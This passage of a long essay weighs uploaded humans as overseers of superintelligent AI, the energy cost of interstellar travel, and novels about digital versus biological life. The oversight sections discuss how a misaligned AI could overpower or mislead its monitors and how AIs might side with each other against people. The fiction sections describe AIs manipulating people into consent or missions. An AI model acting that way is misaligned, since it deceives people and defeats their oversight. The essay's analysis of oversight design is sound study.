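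Turchin lists other human weaknesses that would matter in a guardian, including changeable moods, mental illness and thoughts of revolt. A guardian without a body or friends might become unstable or feel like a prisoner. People with obsessions such as hoarding do limited damage today mainly because they have limited resources, but someone who could overrule a superintelligence wouldn't have that limit. Turchin proposes using narrow AI (software that handles only certain tasks) to support the upload and correct its bad behaviour. After the transition, though, that software would probably come from the AI that the upload was supposed to judge, so using it might reduce *h* but increase *c*.

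A commenter under Dearnaley's post suggests editing the upload. The commenter expects that researchers with complete access to an emulated brain could produce something far better aligned than an ordinary neural network. The commenter calls this dystopian but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it. Such editing would be an example of the mistreatment that Bradley and Saad want AI development to avoid, and it would give whoever did it control over the guardian's judgement.

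Even kind and stable uploads might cause a disaster by accident. One might run a physics experiment that went wrong. Another might grow impatient with biological people, who would seem to take hours to finish a sentence, and merge everybody into a single mind because all its forecasts showed they would be happier. At 1,000 times human speed, a guardian would live through a million years in a thousand calendar years. To keep the total risk over that time below 0.4%, its chance of making a catastrophic mistake would have to average less than one in 250 million per experienced year.

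A more capable mind would probably be better at foreseeing dangers, but it would also attempt more dangerous things, and nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone. Limiting what the uploaded guardians can do seems safer than relying on them to be careful. If they could only block decisions, they might delay a cure by mistake, but they couldn't start a dangerous physics experiment.

False alarms would still be common. Suppose the guardians recognise 90% of real failures and wrongly report a failure in 5% of cases where the AI is fine. If the AI has a 2% chance of failing, only about 27% of their alarms would be real. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation before anyone shuts down an AI that runs hospitals.

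### Replacing guardians from saved copies

A guardian who stayed in office for a million subjective years could also drift, perhaps further than the AI. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way to prevent this. An organisation would save one emulation whose loyalties it had tested thoroughly and staff itself with copies. Each copy would work for a short period, then consent to deletion before its values had changed, and a fresh copy would replace it. Shulman calls a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims a superorganism.

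Copies of an uploaded person could fill an army, police force and civil service, with as many as one official for every resident. Shulman recognises that they could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny. This method keeps out new faults but preserves any the original person had, so if that person was easy to flatter, every copy would be too.

Several lineages would be safer than one. Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other enforcing a treaty through joint teams that include copies from both sides. If the members were regularly returned to their saved state, neither side would have to worry about them taking secrets home. Guardians of an AI could work in similar teams. Each country would choose its own lineage, and any member could raise the alarm in public.

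Robin Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that Shulman underestimates the drawbacks of keeping values the same. Values are more widely shared within companies and teams than within nations, and within organisms than within species. Parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and their values may change as they do. Short-lived copies would avoid this but lose what they learned, because there may be no easy way to combine the skills of copies that have adapted to different jobs. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade can provide most of the benefits of coordination with fewer drawbacks.

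Losing what each copy learns is a serious problem for a guardian, because the AI would keep changing while each new copy started with the same knowledge as the last. Suppose that each copy serves for a month, and that every decade of history adds a day of reading before a copy can understand its job. After 300 years, copies would spend the whole month reading. Somebody would have to write a shorter briefing, and if the AI wrote it, the copies would be judging the AI by the AI's own account of events.

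Fixed values also raise the same problem as giving the earliest deliberators a veto, because a guardian with the values of 2050 might treat a moral reform in 2350 as a failure of the AI. The guardian would do less damage if its job were only to protect people's ability to change course.

Old copies might be more useful as witnesses. People who grow up alongside a drifting AI may drift with it without noticing. A copy saved before they were born could compare the world with what it remembered and tell them what had changed. A long-lived biological person might do this too, but would have changed and forgotten a lot. Someone vitrified at the start could do it without being uploaded, but only once, because they would then become part of the new world. The saved copy could be started afresh again in a hundred years.

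### Needless or powerless

Nobody needs uploads to correct an aligned superintelligence, and a misaligned one can defeat them because it is much more capable and probably runs their computers. Running the uploads faster wouldn't close the gap in capability. Turchin estimates that a 1,000-fold speedup would improve an upload's performance only by about the logarithm of 1,000, a factor of three to seven depending on the base.

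An AI could fall somewhere between perfect alignment and complete hostility, so the dilemma is not decisive. It might serve people well in medicine and badly in education. It might still obey court orders after its judgement had become unreliable, in which case the uploads would only have to find the fault and persuade a court. If there were several systems, one might fail while the others could still help.

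The table gives invented figures for three kinds of failure. It assumes that the uploads themselves are sound.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Chance that uploads put it right | Chance that biological people would do so without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and complete | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow, in an AI that still accepts correction | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Limited to one of several AI systems | 20% | 70% | 40% |

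Averaged over all failures, the uploads succeed half the time, which is the value of *s* in the first example. They can do nothing about sudden failures but are useful against the others.

The last column shows a problem with this answer. The failures that uploads could correct are often slow or limited enough for biological people to correct as well. Uploads add only the difference, which averages 18% in the table. With *a* at 2% and *c* at 60%, this lowers the limit on *h* from 0.4% to about 0.14%.

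Uploads would help most with failures that happen too fast for ordinary humans to respond but slowly enough for uploads to do so. If a failure took a day to become irreversible, uploads running at 1,000 times human speed would have nearly three years of subjective time, but at the fivefold limit of current hardware they would have only five days. A parliament could deal with a failure that took a century, if its members noticed it.

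There is also a conflict between *s* and *h*. Dearnaley wants an aligned AI to police the uploads, but under this safeguard the uploads would police the AI. It is hard to have each check the other, so that things go badly wrong only if both fail, because an AI strong enough to restrain corrupt uploads could also restrain honest ones after it had failed. Giving the uploads enough independent force to overpower the AI would leave nothing able to restrain them if they became corrupt. Legal powers partly avoid this problem, because an AI that still accepts the law would obey the uploads' veto even though they couldn't enforce it.

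### Safeguards that don't need uploads

People could use several independent AIs instead of uploads. If three AIs each had a 2% chance of failing for separate reasons, the chance of all three failing would be about eight in a million. But if one in ten failures had a cause common to all three, such as the same training mistake, that chance would be at least 0.2%. The AIs might also discover that they had more in common with each other than with the people they served.

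Evolution and a human upbringing shaped uploads' minds, so their mistakes might differ from those of AIs that engineers trained in similar ways. This is the best reason to choose uploads over another AI as a safeguard. However, biological people have the same advantage, and an AI can't pause or edit them as easily as it could uploads.

Making decisions reversible would help no matter who made the mistake. An AI might have to test a new school system in one region, keep the old one running elsewhere and wait twenty years before extending it. This would reduce the need for speed, since people who acted slowly could still undo a bad choice. But someone would have to decide what counted as reversible, and a long series of reversible steps can have an irreversible result. If each generation lets machines take over a few more jobs, eventually nobody may know how to run a power station.

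The third alternative is for unenhanced people to keep legal authority over the largest decisions. Their authority would be stronger if every proposal lapsed without their approval, because the AI would then have to wait for them, however fast it thinks. If it could go ahead unless they objected, it could overwhelm them with proposals. They would need secure incomes, an education in the subjects they rule on, and advisers from more than one source. Term limits would become more important, since rejuvenated officials might otherwise stay in office for centuries. The AI could still mislead these people, and if its alignment failed suddenly, it would ignore them.

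All three alternatives leave fewer failures for uploads to correct. They would also be available sooner, because they don't require emulating a brain.

Uploads could be useful as a fast first line of defence under that legal authority. Unenhanced people might appoint them for ten years and let them suspend any of the AI's decisions for a month, after which the decision would go ahead unless biological people stopped it. The uploads could then respond within minutes but couldn't govern. If these restrictions kept *h* to 0.1%, it would be below the limit of 0.14%, and the uploads would make people safer. But if several independent AIs had already halved the chance of an uncorrected failure, the limit would be about 0.07%, and people would be safer without the uploads.

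## Whether humans must be digital to settle space

People who kept legal authority over an AI on Earth could still be unable to reach most of the universe if only software could travel that far. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) gives the usual reason for expecting digital settlers, which is that they have no bodies to keep alive on the journey between stars.

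People can take part in settling space in four ways: owning a share of it, directing the work, travelling, and living at the destination. The first two don't require a person to be digital. Someone on Earth can own part of a distant star system without visiting it, as shareholders do with mines, and can direct its settlement through an AI that acts for them there. Sending a message to a settlement 100 light years away and getting a reply takes 200 years, so a rejuvenated person with 1,400 years left to live could expect about seven exchanges. An upload on Earth would also wait 200 years for each reply, which would feel like 200,000 years if the upload ran at 1,000 times human speed.

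### The energy of a slow ship

At a tenth of the speed of light, one kilogram has an energy of motion of

½ × 1 × (3 × 10⁷)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules.

Hein estimates that carrying one human between stars requires around 100 tonnes, including the habitat and life support. The table compares the energy with humanity's present power use, about 12 trillion watts according to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), and with the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The computer's mass is an assumption.

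| What travels | Energy of motion | Time at humanity's present power | Time at the Sun's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-kilogram computer | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J | 38 seconds | A trillionth of a second |
| One traveller's 100 tonnes | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ J | 43 days | A tenth of a microsecond |
| A ship for 20,000 people | 9 × 10²³ J | 2,400 years | 2 milliseconds |
| Ships for all eight billion people | 3.6 × 10²⁹ J | 950 million years | 16 minutes |

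Launching one passenger would take six weeks of the world's energy, which no country today could supply. A civilisation that collected most of the Sun's light could gather enough energy in about a quarter of an hour to launch everybody alive. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that automated machines could take Mercury apart and turn half of it into solar collectors in about 31 years, because each batch of collectors would power the next round of mining.

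The table leaves out braking and losses. To stop from speed *v* using a rocket with effective exhaust speed *u*, a ship must start with about e^(*v*/*u*) times the mass that arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket has an exhaust speed of about 8.4% of light speed, so a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed must start with about 3.3 times its final mass. They also assume that only a sixth of the Sun's output becomes motion. Braking and losses together raise the energy needed about twentyfold, to a little over two years of the world's energy use for one person, or about five hours of the Sun's output for everybody.

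High speeds are a much bigger problem for heavy ships. To stop from 80% of light speed, the same rocket must launch with about 450,000 times the mass it delivers. A 30-gram machine would need a 14-tonne probe, and one biological traveller would need a 45-million-tonne ship. Launching everybody alive this way would take the Sun's whole output for about 1,800 years, even without losses. Mass doesn't rule out biological travellers at lower speeds, but it nearly does at speeds this high, unless ships can brake some other way, such as against the magnetic field of the galaxy they are entering.

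A body also limits how quickly a ship can accelerate. At the acceleration of gravity on Earth, a ship would take about five weeks to reach a tenth of light speed, and would cover about ten times the distance to Neptune in that time. A laser might push the ship that far, but a fixed launch track would have to be impractically long. A computer that could survive 10,000 times that acceleration would need a track of under five million kilometres, about twelve times the distance to the Moon.

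### Minds as cargo

The first uploads to leave will probably need more than one kilogram of hardware each. Hein estimated in 2016 that a machine with the computing power of a human brain, built around 2050, would have a mass of about 260 tonnes, including its solar panels and radiators, which is more than twice a biological traveller's share of a ship's mass. He extrapolated hardware trends and expected the digital ship to become lighter than the biological one between 2050 and 2060.

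Hein's probe has no power source between stars, so its AI stays switched off until it arrives. An upload on board could be paused in the same way.

The computer's weight stops mattering if the ship carries only a stored scan and a machine that can build a computer from local rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that such a machine could weigh 30 grams, with 500 tonnes as a cautious upper limit. They point out that a one-gram acorn can grow into a large tree that makes more acorns. Their machine, though, would have to start on an asteroid, without the soil an acorn grows in.

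The minds themselves would weigh almost nothing. Researchers have stored data in DNA at 6 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. A brain's wiring takes 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits by the 2026 LessWrong memo's estimate, so a gram of DNA could hold about 35,000 people. The densest storage Armstrong and Sandberg consider reasonably imaginable is a diamond in which two kinds of carbon atom serve as ones and zeros. A gram of it could hold about three million people.

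Stored minds also suit dangerous journeys because they can be copied. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit an unshielded probe with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that only about one such probe in 31 would survive the longest routes, so they would send 40 to each galaxy. Few people would accept a 3% chance of arriving, but a person could put the same scan on all 40 probes. If the losses were independent, the chance of at least one arriving would be about 73%, or 99% with 140 probes.

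### Minds as signals

A mind could also travel at the speed of light, as a radio or laser signal, and wouldn't have to brake. A probe would have to go first to build a receiver, but the person could leave before it arrived. A probe travelling 100 light years at half the speed of light would take 200 years, so a signal sent 100 years after it would arrive at the same time. If the probe had failed, the signal would be lost, but the person could try again from the scan kept at home.

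Transmitting a mind doesn't necessarily take less energy than sending it by ship. At a billion bits per second, the memo's 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits would take about 197 days to send. A one-gigawatt transmitter would use about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ joules in that time, nearly 40 times the energy needed to launch the one-kilogram computer. Both the transmission speed and the power are invented, and a superintelligence could probably improve on them.

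*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) uses the idea of a transportation bandwidth between stars to question theories about how interstellar societies collapse. Bandwidth is also useful for comparing ships with signals. A ship travelling at a tenth of light speed would take 42 years to reach the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, but could bring 35,000 people stored in its gram of DNA. The transmitter above would deliver its first person there in under five years, and about 70 people by the time the ship arrived.

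Sending a mind by signal copies it and leaves the original in place. Suppose Ines, an upload, wants to move to the nearest star rather than have a twin there. She could ask an operator to delete the original once the copy reported its arrival. But the report would not reach Earth until more than eight years after the signal left, and by then the Ines on Earth would have lived eight years that the traveller had not. The operator would do better to pause her when the signal left and restart her only if no report came.

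Sending a mind by signal also requires great trust, because whoever ran the receiver would have full power over Ines. She would need an AI at the other end that was still loyal to the people who had sent it, perhaps thousands of years earlier.

### Routes for people who want a biological life

A person could travel as data and still live in a biological body on arrival. They could send a stored scan by ship or signal and have a new body made at the destination (re-embodiment), if they accepted being copied and the AI there could build a living brain. A ship would carry the same few grams of data storage as for an upload, so the figure of 100 tonnes per traveller applies only to people who insist on taking their present body.

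Rejuvenated people might reach nearby stars without any special method. If the ship were as safe as a rich country today, their yearly death risk would be 0.07%, and about 3% of them would die on a 42-year voyage. A voyage of 100 light years would take 1,000 years, and about half the passengers would die. An AI would have to keep the air, water and farms working the whole time, with no help from outside.

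**Suspended animation** would spare passengers the wait and make the ship lighter, since sleepers don't need farms or living space. If each sleeper needed only one tonne of equipment, launching one would take about as much energy as the world now uses in ten hours. So far, researchers have recovered activity only in vitrified mouse brain tissue, after a week at most. The AI would have to fly the ship alone, repair the passengers and wake them. Radiation damage, including a little from the body's own potassium, would slowly build up because vitrified cells can't repair themselves. On a long enough voyage, the AI might have to repair so much of each passenger that they would begin to resemble someone it had rebuilt.

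**Generation ships** carry people whose descendants reach the destination. Hein cites an estimate that at least 20,000 people would have to go. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the "whole host of social problems" on a ship with human couples aboard. One is that people born on the way never agreed to the voyage. The AI would have to keep a small, closed habitat livable for centuries and might also have to settle disputes among the people aboard. But rejuvenation removes the main reason for such ships on routes to nearby stars, because the people who set out could live to arrive.

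**Embryos** would need very little room. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) describes a "Founder" probe that prepares a habitat for humans as part of an embryo programme. Hein mentions sending single human cells and having an AI raise the children. This route demands the most of the AI, because the first generation would have no human adult within light years. The AI would have to comfort the children, teach them to speak and leave them alone when they need it. Embryos could spread humanity without uploading, but they wouldn't take anyone now alive to another star.

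Other galaxies are much harder to reach in a body. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so a ship at a tenth of light speed would take 25 million years, or about 18,000 lifetimes even for people whose bodies are rejuvenated. Time passes more slowly aboard a ship near light speed, which could shorten the trip for its passengers. But Ord points out that the more time slows, the more energy the launch takes and the harder dust hits the ship, and he expects such journeys to be particularly difficult for biological humans. They would probably have to travel between galaxies as scans or embryos.

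Living at the destination is the easier part of settling space. Probes that can build solar collectors could also build rotating habitats with air and artificial gravity, so settlers wouldn't need an Earth-like planet. An upload would need far less construction because it could live in a computer on a bare rock. But a biological person who wanted to explore the rock could steer a robot from orbit.

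### What slower expansion costs

Biological settlers might leave later than uploads, because their ships and habitats take longer to build, and they might also travel more slowly. According to Ord's figures, the losses from leaving later and from travelling more slowly are very different.

The accelerating expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still reachable at light speed and that roughly three become unreachable each year, as the reachable volume shrinks by one part in five billion. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. If people took a thousand years to decide whether uploading was death, they would lose about 3,000 galaxies, or 0.00002% of the total.

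The weight of the ships matters just as little on this scale. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching 30-gram machines at 80% of light speed to all 762 million galaxies within range would take six hours of the Sun's output. With 500-tonne payloads, about what five biological travellers would need, it would take 11,400 years of that output. Only about two in a million galaxies would move out of reach during that time.

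Traveling slower would put far more galaxies out of reach than leaving later. The distance a ship can reach is proportional to its speed, and the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of that distance, so ships at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as ships near light speed. A ship 1% faster would reach about 3% more galaxies, which would make up for a delay of about 150 million years. Anyone who wanted to reach as many galaxies as possible should therefore wait for fast ships.

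Stops on the way barely reduce how far travellers can go. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the distance that light can still cover, about 16.6 billion light years, as the limit on travel. Each stop reduces that limit by the distance light could have covered in that time. A hundred stops of a thousand years each would reduce it by less than one part in 100,000.

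All of this assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord warns that the model isn't settled and that his limits may not hold if it is wrong. Either way, our own galaxy and its closest neighbours will stay within reach for a very long time, because gravity holds them together.

Even a thousandth of the reachable galaxies would contain at least 10¹⁸ stars on Ord's figures, or more than 100 million for each person alive, so being limited to slow travel would be no hardship for existing people. Giving up the other 99.9% would be a terrible waste to someone who counts every life that could have existed but didn't as a loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom describes suns that are "illuminating and heating empty rooms" while an advanced civilisation could be using their energy to support worthwhile lives. But fast probes could start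 new populations, biological or digital, in all the reachable galaxies without anyone alive today having to upload.

Digital minds may also be able to do more computing with each star's energy. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the background temperature of space could be a trillionth of today's, so the same energy might allow a trillion times as much computing. Living bodies can't benefit because they have to stay warm. Other researchers have questioned the strategy of waiting, though, and Ord adds that it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such temperatures.

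### Faster settlers

Slow settlers may find their star already taken when they arrive. A ship at a tenth of light speed takes 1,000 years to travel 100 light years. A ship that left 700 years later at half the speed of light would arrive a century earlier. *SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of research on extraterrestrial intelligence, describes an argument that the first probe to reach a star might be the most advanced one. Engineers may also keep postponing a launch because next year's ship would be lighter and cheaper, a related problem that Hein calls the "waiting paradox".

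Armstrong and Sandberg list several reasons to settle space quickly. Some groups may want to escape a government, the government may want to stop them, and a civilisation may fear that a rival will seize resources and use them against it. They suggest that a dominant group could send "police probes" everywhere to guard galaxies without using them.

Races to claim stars would be between probes, and a biological person's probe can be just as fast as an upload's. It could claim a star, build a habitat and hold it until the settlers arrived. Biological people could therefore keep a share without uploading, provided that the other settlers respected the claim. News of a theft 100 light years away would take a century to reach Earth, and help would take at least another century to get there. So the settlers would need an AI at the star that was strong enough to enforce an agreement on claims and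 acceptable to everybody who had signed it.

The AI's aims might also drift while it waited. Armstrong and Sandberg expect few rounds of copying between the home civilisation and its most distant outposts, because each probe flies straight to its target. That limits copying errors, but a guard could still change its aims during a million years alone. Uploads could go with the probes and watch over the claim, though they might drift too. They could limit this by staying paused and waking for one day every thousand years, which would give them less than three years of experience in a million. An AI could be paused in the same way, but owners who worry that the AI was never quite loyal might prefer to send a person they know.

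Someone who wants to be among the first people in another galaxy can't leave the early work to a probe. In practice they would have to travel with it as data. They would wake as an upload or in a new body, depending on what the probe could build when it arrived.

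## Novels and stories that compare the two futures

Novelists have for decades imagined people choosing between a biological life under aligned AI and a life as software, a choice nobody can yet observe. Stories can show what daily life might be like and bring out drawbacks that arguments leave out. But they are poor evidence of what people would choose, because the author decides what the AI is like, what the characters want and how everything turns out.

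### Life under benevolent Minds

In the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, people can upload themselves, but most don't. The Culture is a civilisation of thirty trillion people, most of whom live in huge artificial habitats in space. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and many of the habitats. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) explains how this fictional civilisation works.

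Its people are biological, with redesigned genes. They can switch off pain, recover from terrible wounds and release mood-changing drugs from their own glands. They usually live for 350 to 400 years and then die, because they think death gives shape to a life. That lifespan is less than a third of Bostrom's estimate for a rejuvenated body.

People in Banks's Culture don't have to die. Some choose biological immortality. Others have an AI take on their personality and, as Banks puts it, "die happy feeling they continue to exist elsewhere", which leaves open whether they do. Others go into Storage and sleep until something interesting happens, or wake at ever longer intervals. A sleeper who started with one year and doubled the interval each time would reach a billion years in the future after thirty wakings.

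Banks mostly explains the preference for biological life as a fashion. In some eras the Culture's people lived largely in virtual worlds, and in others they reshaped themselves into new subspecies. By the time of the novels they have returned, probably temporarily, to a more traditional way of living. A tourist could send a copy to a distant star and absorb its memories later, much as Ruth did with her voyage, but up to a tenth of citizens may be travelling in person at any time. Where nobody is ill, poor or afraid, uploading could well become a matter of taste, even though fashion seems a slight reason for such an important choice. Tastes might then swing back and forth for thousands of years.

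Banks's essay doesn't explain why people don't try to become Minds. One reason might be that a Mind isn't an enlarged human. Other AIs design it to want to explore and understand, and it runs a ship as a brain runs a body. A person who grew to that size might keep very little of their original self, like Nadia after her ten doublings, and would gain few comforts beyond those the Minds already provide for free.

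Every citizen of the Culture, human or machine, formally has one vote on how it is run, and anyone can call a referendum on anything. A machine usually carries out the result, while humans take turns as liaison officers. People have less say aboard a starship, which doesn't need them. Banks describes their status there as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", though he says even the most arrogant ships pretend to listen when their guests ask for a detour to see a supernova. Banks accepts something close to the pet-like life that Buterin feared, and imagines most people enjoying it.

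He doesn't think enjoyment is enough. People hate to feel useless, he writes, so the Culture's humans rely on the good works of Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, to feel "vicariously useful". Only a few of them do the dangerous work themselves. One is Jernau Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, a famous game player who has grown bored with his comfortable life. Special Circumstances, the part of Contact that handles its dirty tricks, sends him to a cruel empire where skill at a very complicated game decides who rules. He risks his life, and his success helps to bring the empire down, but the machines planned the mission, manipulated him into accepting it and hid its purpose from him.

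Horza, the main character of Banks's *Consider Phlebas*, holds the opposite view and fights for the Culture's enemies because he distrusts its machines. According to Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011), he gradually loses his prejudices and realises that he has been on the wrong side. A different novelist could have written the story so that Horza was right.

In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, Jacobs (2009) describes the Culture as liberalism on the largest possible scale, but finds dark places in it and perhaps the beginnings of its own critique. Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, recalls a friend who began to explain the Culture by describing the street dogs of Thailand. She said that any breed released there turns into the same universal dog within a couple of generations. If civilisations converge similarly, the citizens' contentment may show only which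 way of life spreads best, not which one people would choose on reflection. Of these criticisms, Banks comes closest to conceding Yudkowsky's complaint that the Minds don't need the humans.

The Culture also depends on Minds that have stayed kind for thousands of years. Banks says that the few AIs with serious personality problems can choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile. This approach works while most of the others are sound, but it wouldn't help if all the Minds' values drifted at the same time.

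### Software citizens, robots and biological holdouts

Most of the humans in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* are software. In a review of the novel, Yee (2000) describes the three branches of humanity in 2975. Citizens live inside computers called polises. Gleisners are also software, but each has a humanoid robot body. Fleshers keep biological bodies, and some have altered themselves so much that they can no longer understand other fleshers. In response, a group called the bridgers have modified their own minds to form a chain of intermediates between the different kinds of flesher.

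The citizens can do much of what uploads might hope to do. According to the Publishers Weekly review, they have children who were never biological, make art and try to solve the great mysteries of mathematics. They can change their values by installing a package called an outlook. When two neutron stars collide and the radiation devastates life on Earth, the polises survive. Some citizens later send a thousand copies of their polis to different stars.

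Polis citizens risk losing touch with the physical world and the people who still live in it. Some polises encourage their citizens to spend their time in simulations. The gleisners think the citizens have become remote and self-absorbed, and insist on living at the same speed as biological people. When a citizen called Yatima borrows an abandoned gleisner body to warn the fleshers about the radiation, many of them suspect a trick to make them upload. The warning is true, but the two groups have been apart for so long that the fleshers have little reason to trust it.

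The gleisners live in robot bodies but are as digital as the citizens, which shows that being software needn't cut anybody off from the physical world. People in *Diaspora* drift apart because they live at different speeds and pay attention to different things. A biological person who spent every day in virtual reality could become as remote as a citizen, and an upload in a robot body could spend its days gardening.

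*Diaspora* makes biological life look dangerous, but Egan chose a danger, a burst of radiation, that software in an underground computer survives more easily than people on the surface do. The novel also has no superintelligence that looks after everyone. An aligned one might have seen the collision coming and built shelters, so the fleshers' deaths are a weak objection to the substitution argument.

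### An AI that needs people's consent

"Friendship Is Optimal", an online novella by the writer Iceman, is about an AI that wants everyone to upload. A toy company commissions a game based on its cartoon ponies, and an AI called CelestAI runs it. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, CelestAI's only drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". It can do this best by uploading people into its virtual world, but they have to agree.

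Requiring consent protects people very little, because CelestAI understands psychology so well that it can arrange events until almost anyone says yes. Civilisation slowly collapses as people upload, which gives those who remain another reason to go. Suppose, for illustration, that a reluctant person had a 10% chance of giving in each year. After twenty years, only about 12% of such people would still be holding out, since the AI needs them to agree only once. A well-meaning AI could do the same if it believed that uploading was good for people, so an aligned one would have to limit how often it asked and how hard it pushed.

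CelestAI also creates new friends for each upload. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on how AI might go wrong, points out that these friends are full people with as much moral worth as the upload, although they exist only to be the perfect supporting cast. The essay suggests that one reason to make them is that people would resent watching a superior being do everything better than they could. It also describes the AI-assisted games in such a future as a distraction from people's loss of a destiny independent of the AI. The Culture's citizens have much the same problem, although they have not uploaded.

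Readers split fairly evenly over whether the story describes a utopia or a horrifying dystopia, according to Gwern's *MLP*. A typical reaction, Gwern writes, is that it would be hell, but better than today's world. TV Tropes calls the story cosmic horror and says some readers needed that explained to them. In a 2023 post, *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, Iceman argued that real AI had turned out differently. Image generators, for example, don't generate plans and score them against a goal, and language models seem to learn human values from human writing. *Varieties of Doom* calls this retraction premature. Even if Iceman is right about how AI works, a system could be very persuasive without being built like CelestAI.

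### Uploads that fall behind

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* has no friendly AI. It follows three generations of a family through the arrival of superintelligence. An uploaded crew, with no bodies to carry, visits another star in a ship the size of a drinks can. Back home, far more capable minds are dismantling the inner planets to build computers. They trade in a system called Economics 2.0, in which nobody can take part and remain recognisably human. Uploads and biological people alike end up as refugees in the outer solar system.

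The uploads in Stross's *Accelerando* fall behind much as uploads in an open market probably would. But the novel has no aligned superintelligence that could enforce people's rights, so readers can't tell whether one would have been enough.

### Merging by small steps

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and writer, admires *Accelerando* and has set a story in a future inspired by it. His best-known story about uploading, *The Gentle Romance* (Ngo, 2025), is much gentler. It follows a lonely man who reluctantly switches on the AI assistant in his glasses, then adds a service that predicts what he would think after longer reflection. He calls this service his meta-self and soon sends it to meetings in his place. Brain scanners make it more accurate, and eventually he can run copies of parts of his mind in the cloud.

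He feels uneasy about shutting the copies down, so he has surgeons implant a device that writes their memories into his brain. Over the next decade his meta-self grows to fill hundreds of processors. His brain becomes a small, slow part of it, and he feels more alive when his body is asleep. He and his wife Elena lie down together in a hospital and give up their bodies. Later they merge into one person, have three children who were never biological, and join a hivemind. Billions of people stay biological or upload as individuals, though more of them join hiveminds over time.

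No step in the story seems much larger than the one before, as in Chalmers's gradual uploading. The man "barely feels the transition" in the hospital, but a perfect copy would report the same thing. Ngo can settle whether the man survives by continuing to narrate from his point of view, but a real patient would have no narrator. Some readers find the hospital scene horrifying and think the couple die there, while others find the story hopeful.

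Early on, the AI predicts that the man will look back with love on his present self, and in the last scene he does. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the AI spent the years in between helping him become someone who would feel that way. He gets chances to stop, and the hivemind temporarily splits so that each member can decide alone whether to leave for the stars. But by then he finds being alone in his own mind so strange and lonely that he decides at once.

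Ngo says in *Book Announcement*, which introduces a collection of his fiction, that the struggle to hold on to our identities links the stories. He has also told readers that he believes symbiosis can bring very large gains when people are careful and skilful enough, and that AI supplies most of the skill in this story. The happy ending therefore assumes an AI that wants the man to flourish and knows how to help him. In the story, the AI also helps him find friends and meet Elena without giving up his brain, and he is happily married before he leaves his body.

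### A copied mind at work

qntm's short story "Lena" takes the form of an encyclopedia article from the future. Its subject is MMAcevedo, the first working brain scan, which researchers make in 2031. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of "Lena" from an AI Perspective*, traces the scan from its early popularity to overuse and obsolescence. People copy the file and put it to work in enormous numbers. Each copy wakes with the memories of a man who has just been scanned, and each has to be talked or forced into cooperating. The article describes all this in the tone of a product manual, noting for example that copies can "remain relatively docile for thousands of hours".

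"Lena" assumes that a copied human is worth using as a worker. In Banks's Culture novels, by contrast, a machine well below the level of consciousness can do any job. If aligned superintelligence makes such machines possible, nobody will have an economic reason to enslave an upload. But somebody could still misuse a stolen mind out of cruelty or curiosity, and "Lena" shows how little a person can do once others have the file.

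"Lena" has technical oddities as a forecast. In *Lena by qntm*, an online discussion of the story, one reader asks why operators repeat the procedure for gaining cooperation every time they start a copy instead of doing it once and saving the result. The same reader thinks such questions miss the point, because the story is a parable about slavery and labour rights. qntm titled a follow-up essay "'Lena' isn't about uploading". In *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a discussion of that essay, the person who posted the essay notes that earlier readers had talked almost entirely about hypothetical uploads and hardly at all about the present.

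### What the characters lose

The stories disagree about what people should fear most. The table also asks whether uploading is responsible for each loss.

| Work | Main loss | Could it happen without uploading? |
|---|---|---|
| The Culture novels | Importance | Yes, it happens to biological people |
| *Diaspora* | Contact with the physical world | Yes, through virtual reality |
| "Friendship Is Optimal" | Independence | Yes, if an AI manages everyone's life |
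| *Accelerando* | Importance, and then security | Yes, biological people become refugees too |
| "The Gentle Romance" | A separate identity | Partly, through implants and linked brains |
| "Lena" | Control over one's own mind | Slavery could, but not unlimited copying of the victim |

Staying biological does least to prevent the loss of importance and independence, because those losses come from living alongside something far more capable. Gurgeh has his own body and brain, and the machines still manage him. Someone who mainly fears losing their identity or control of their mind has a better reason to refuse uploading, since a biological brain is harder to merge and much harder to copy.

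The characters also differ in whether they mind what happens to them. Ngo's couple gladly give up their separate selves, and one of Egan's citizens could install an outlook that made the physical world seem unimportant. A person deciding beforehand may still consider such a change a loss, even if nobody would feel it as one afterwards. The copies in "Lena" do mind, and their operators treat that as a problem with the product.
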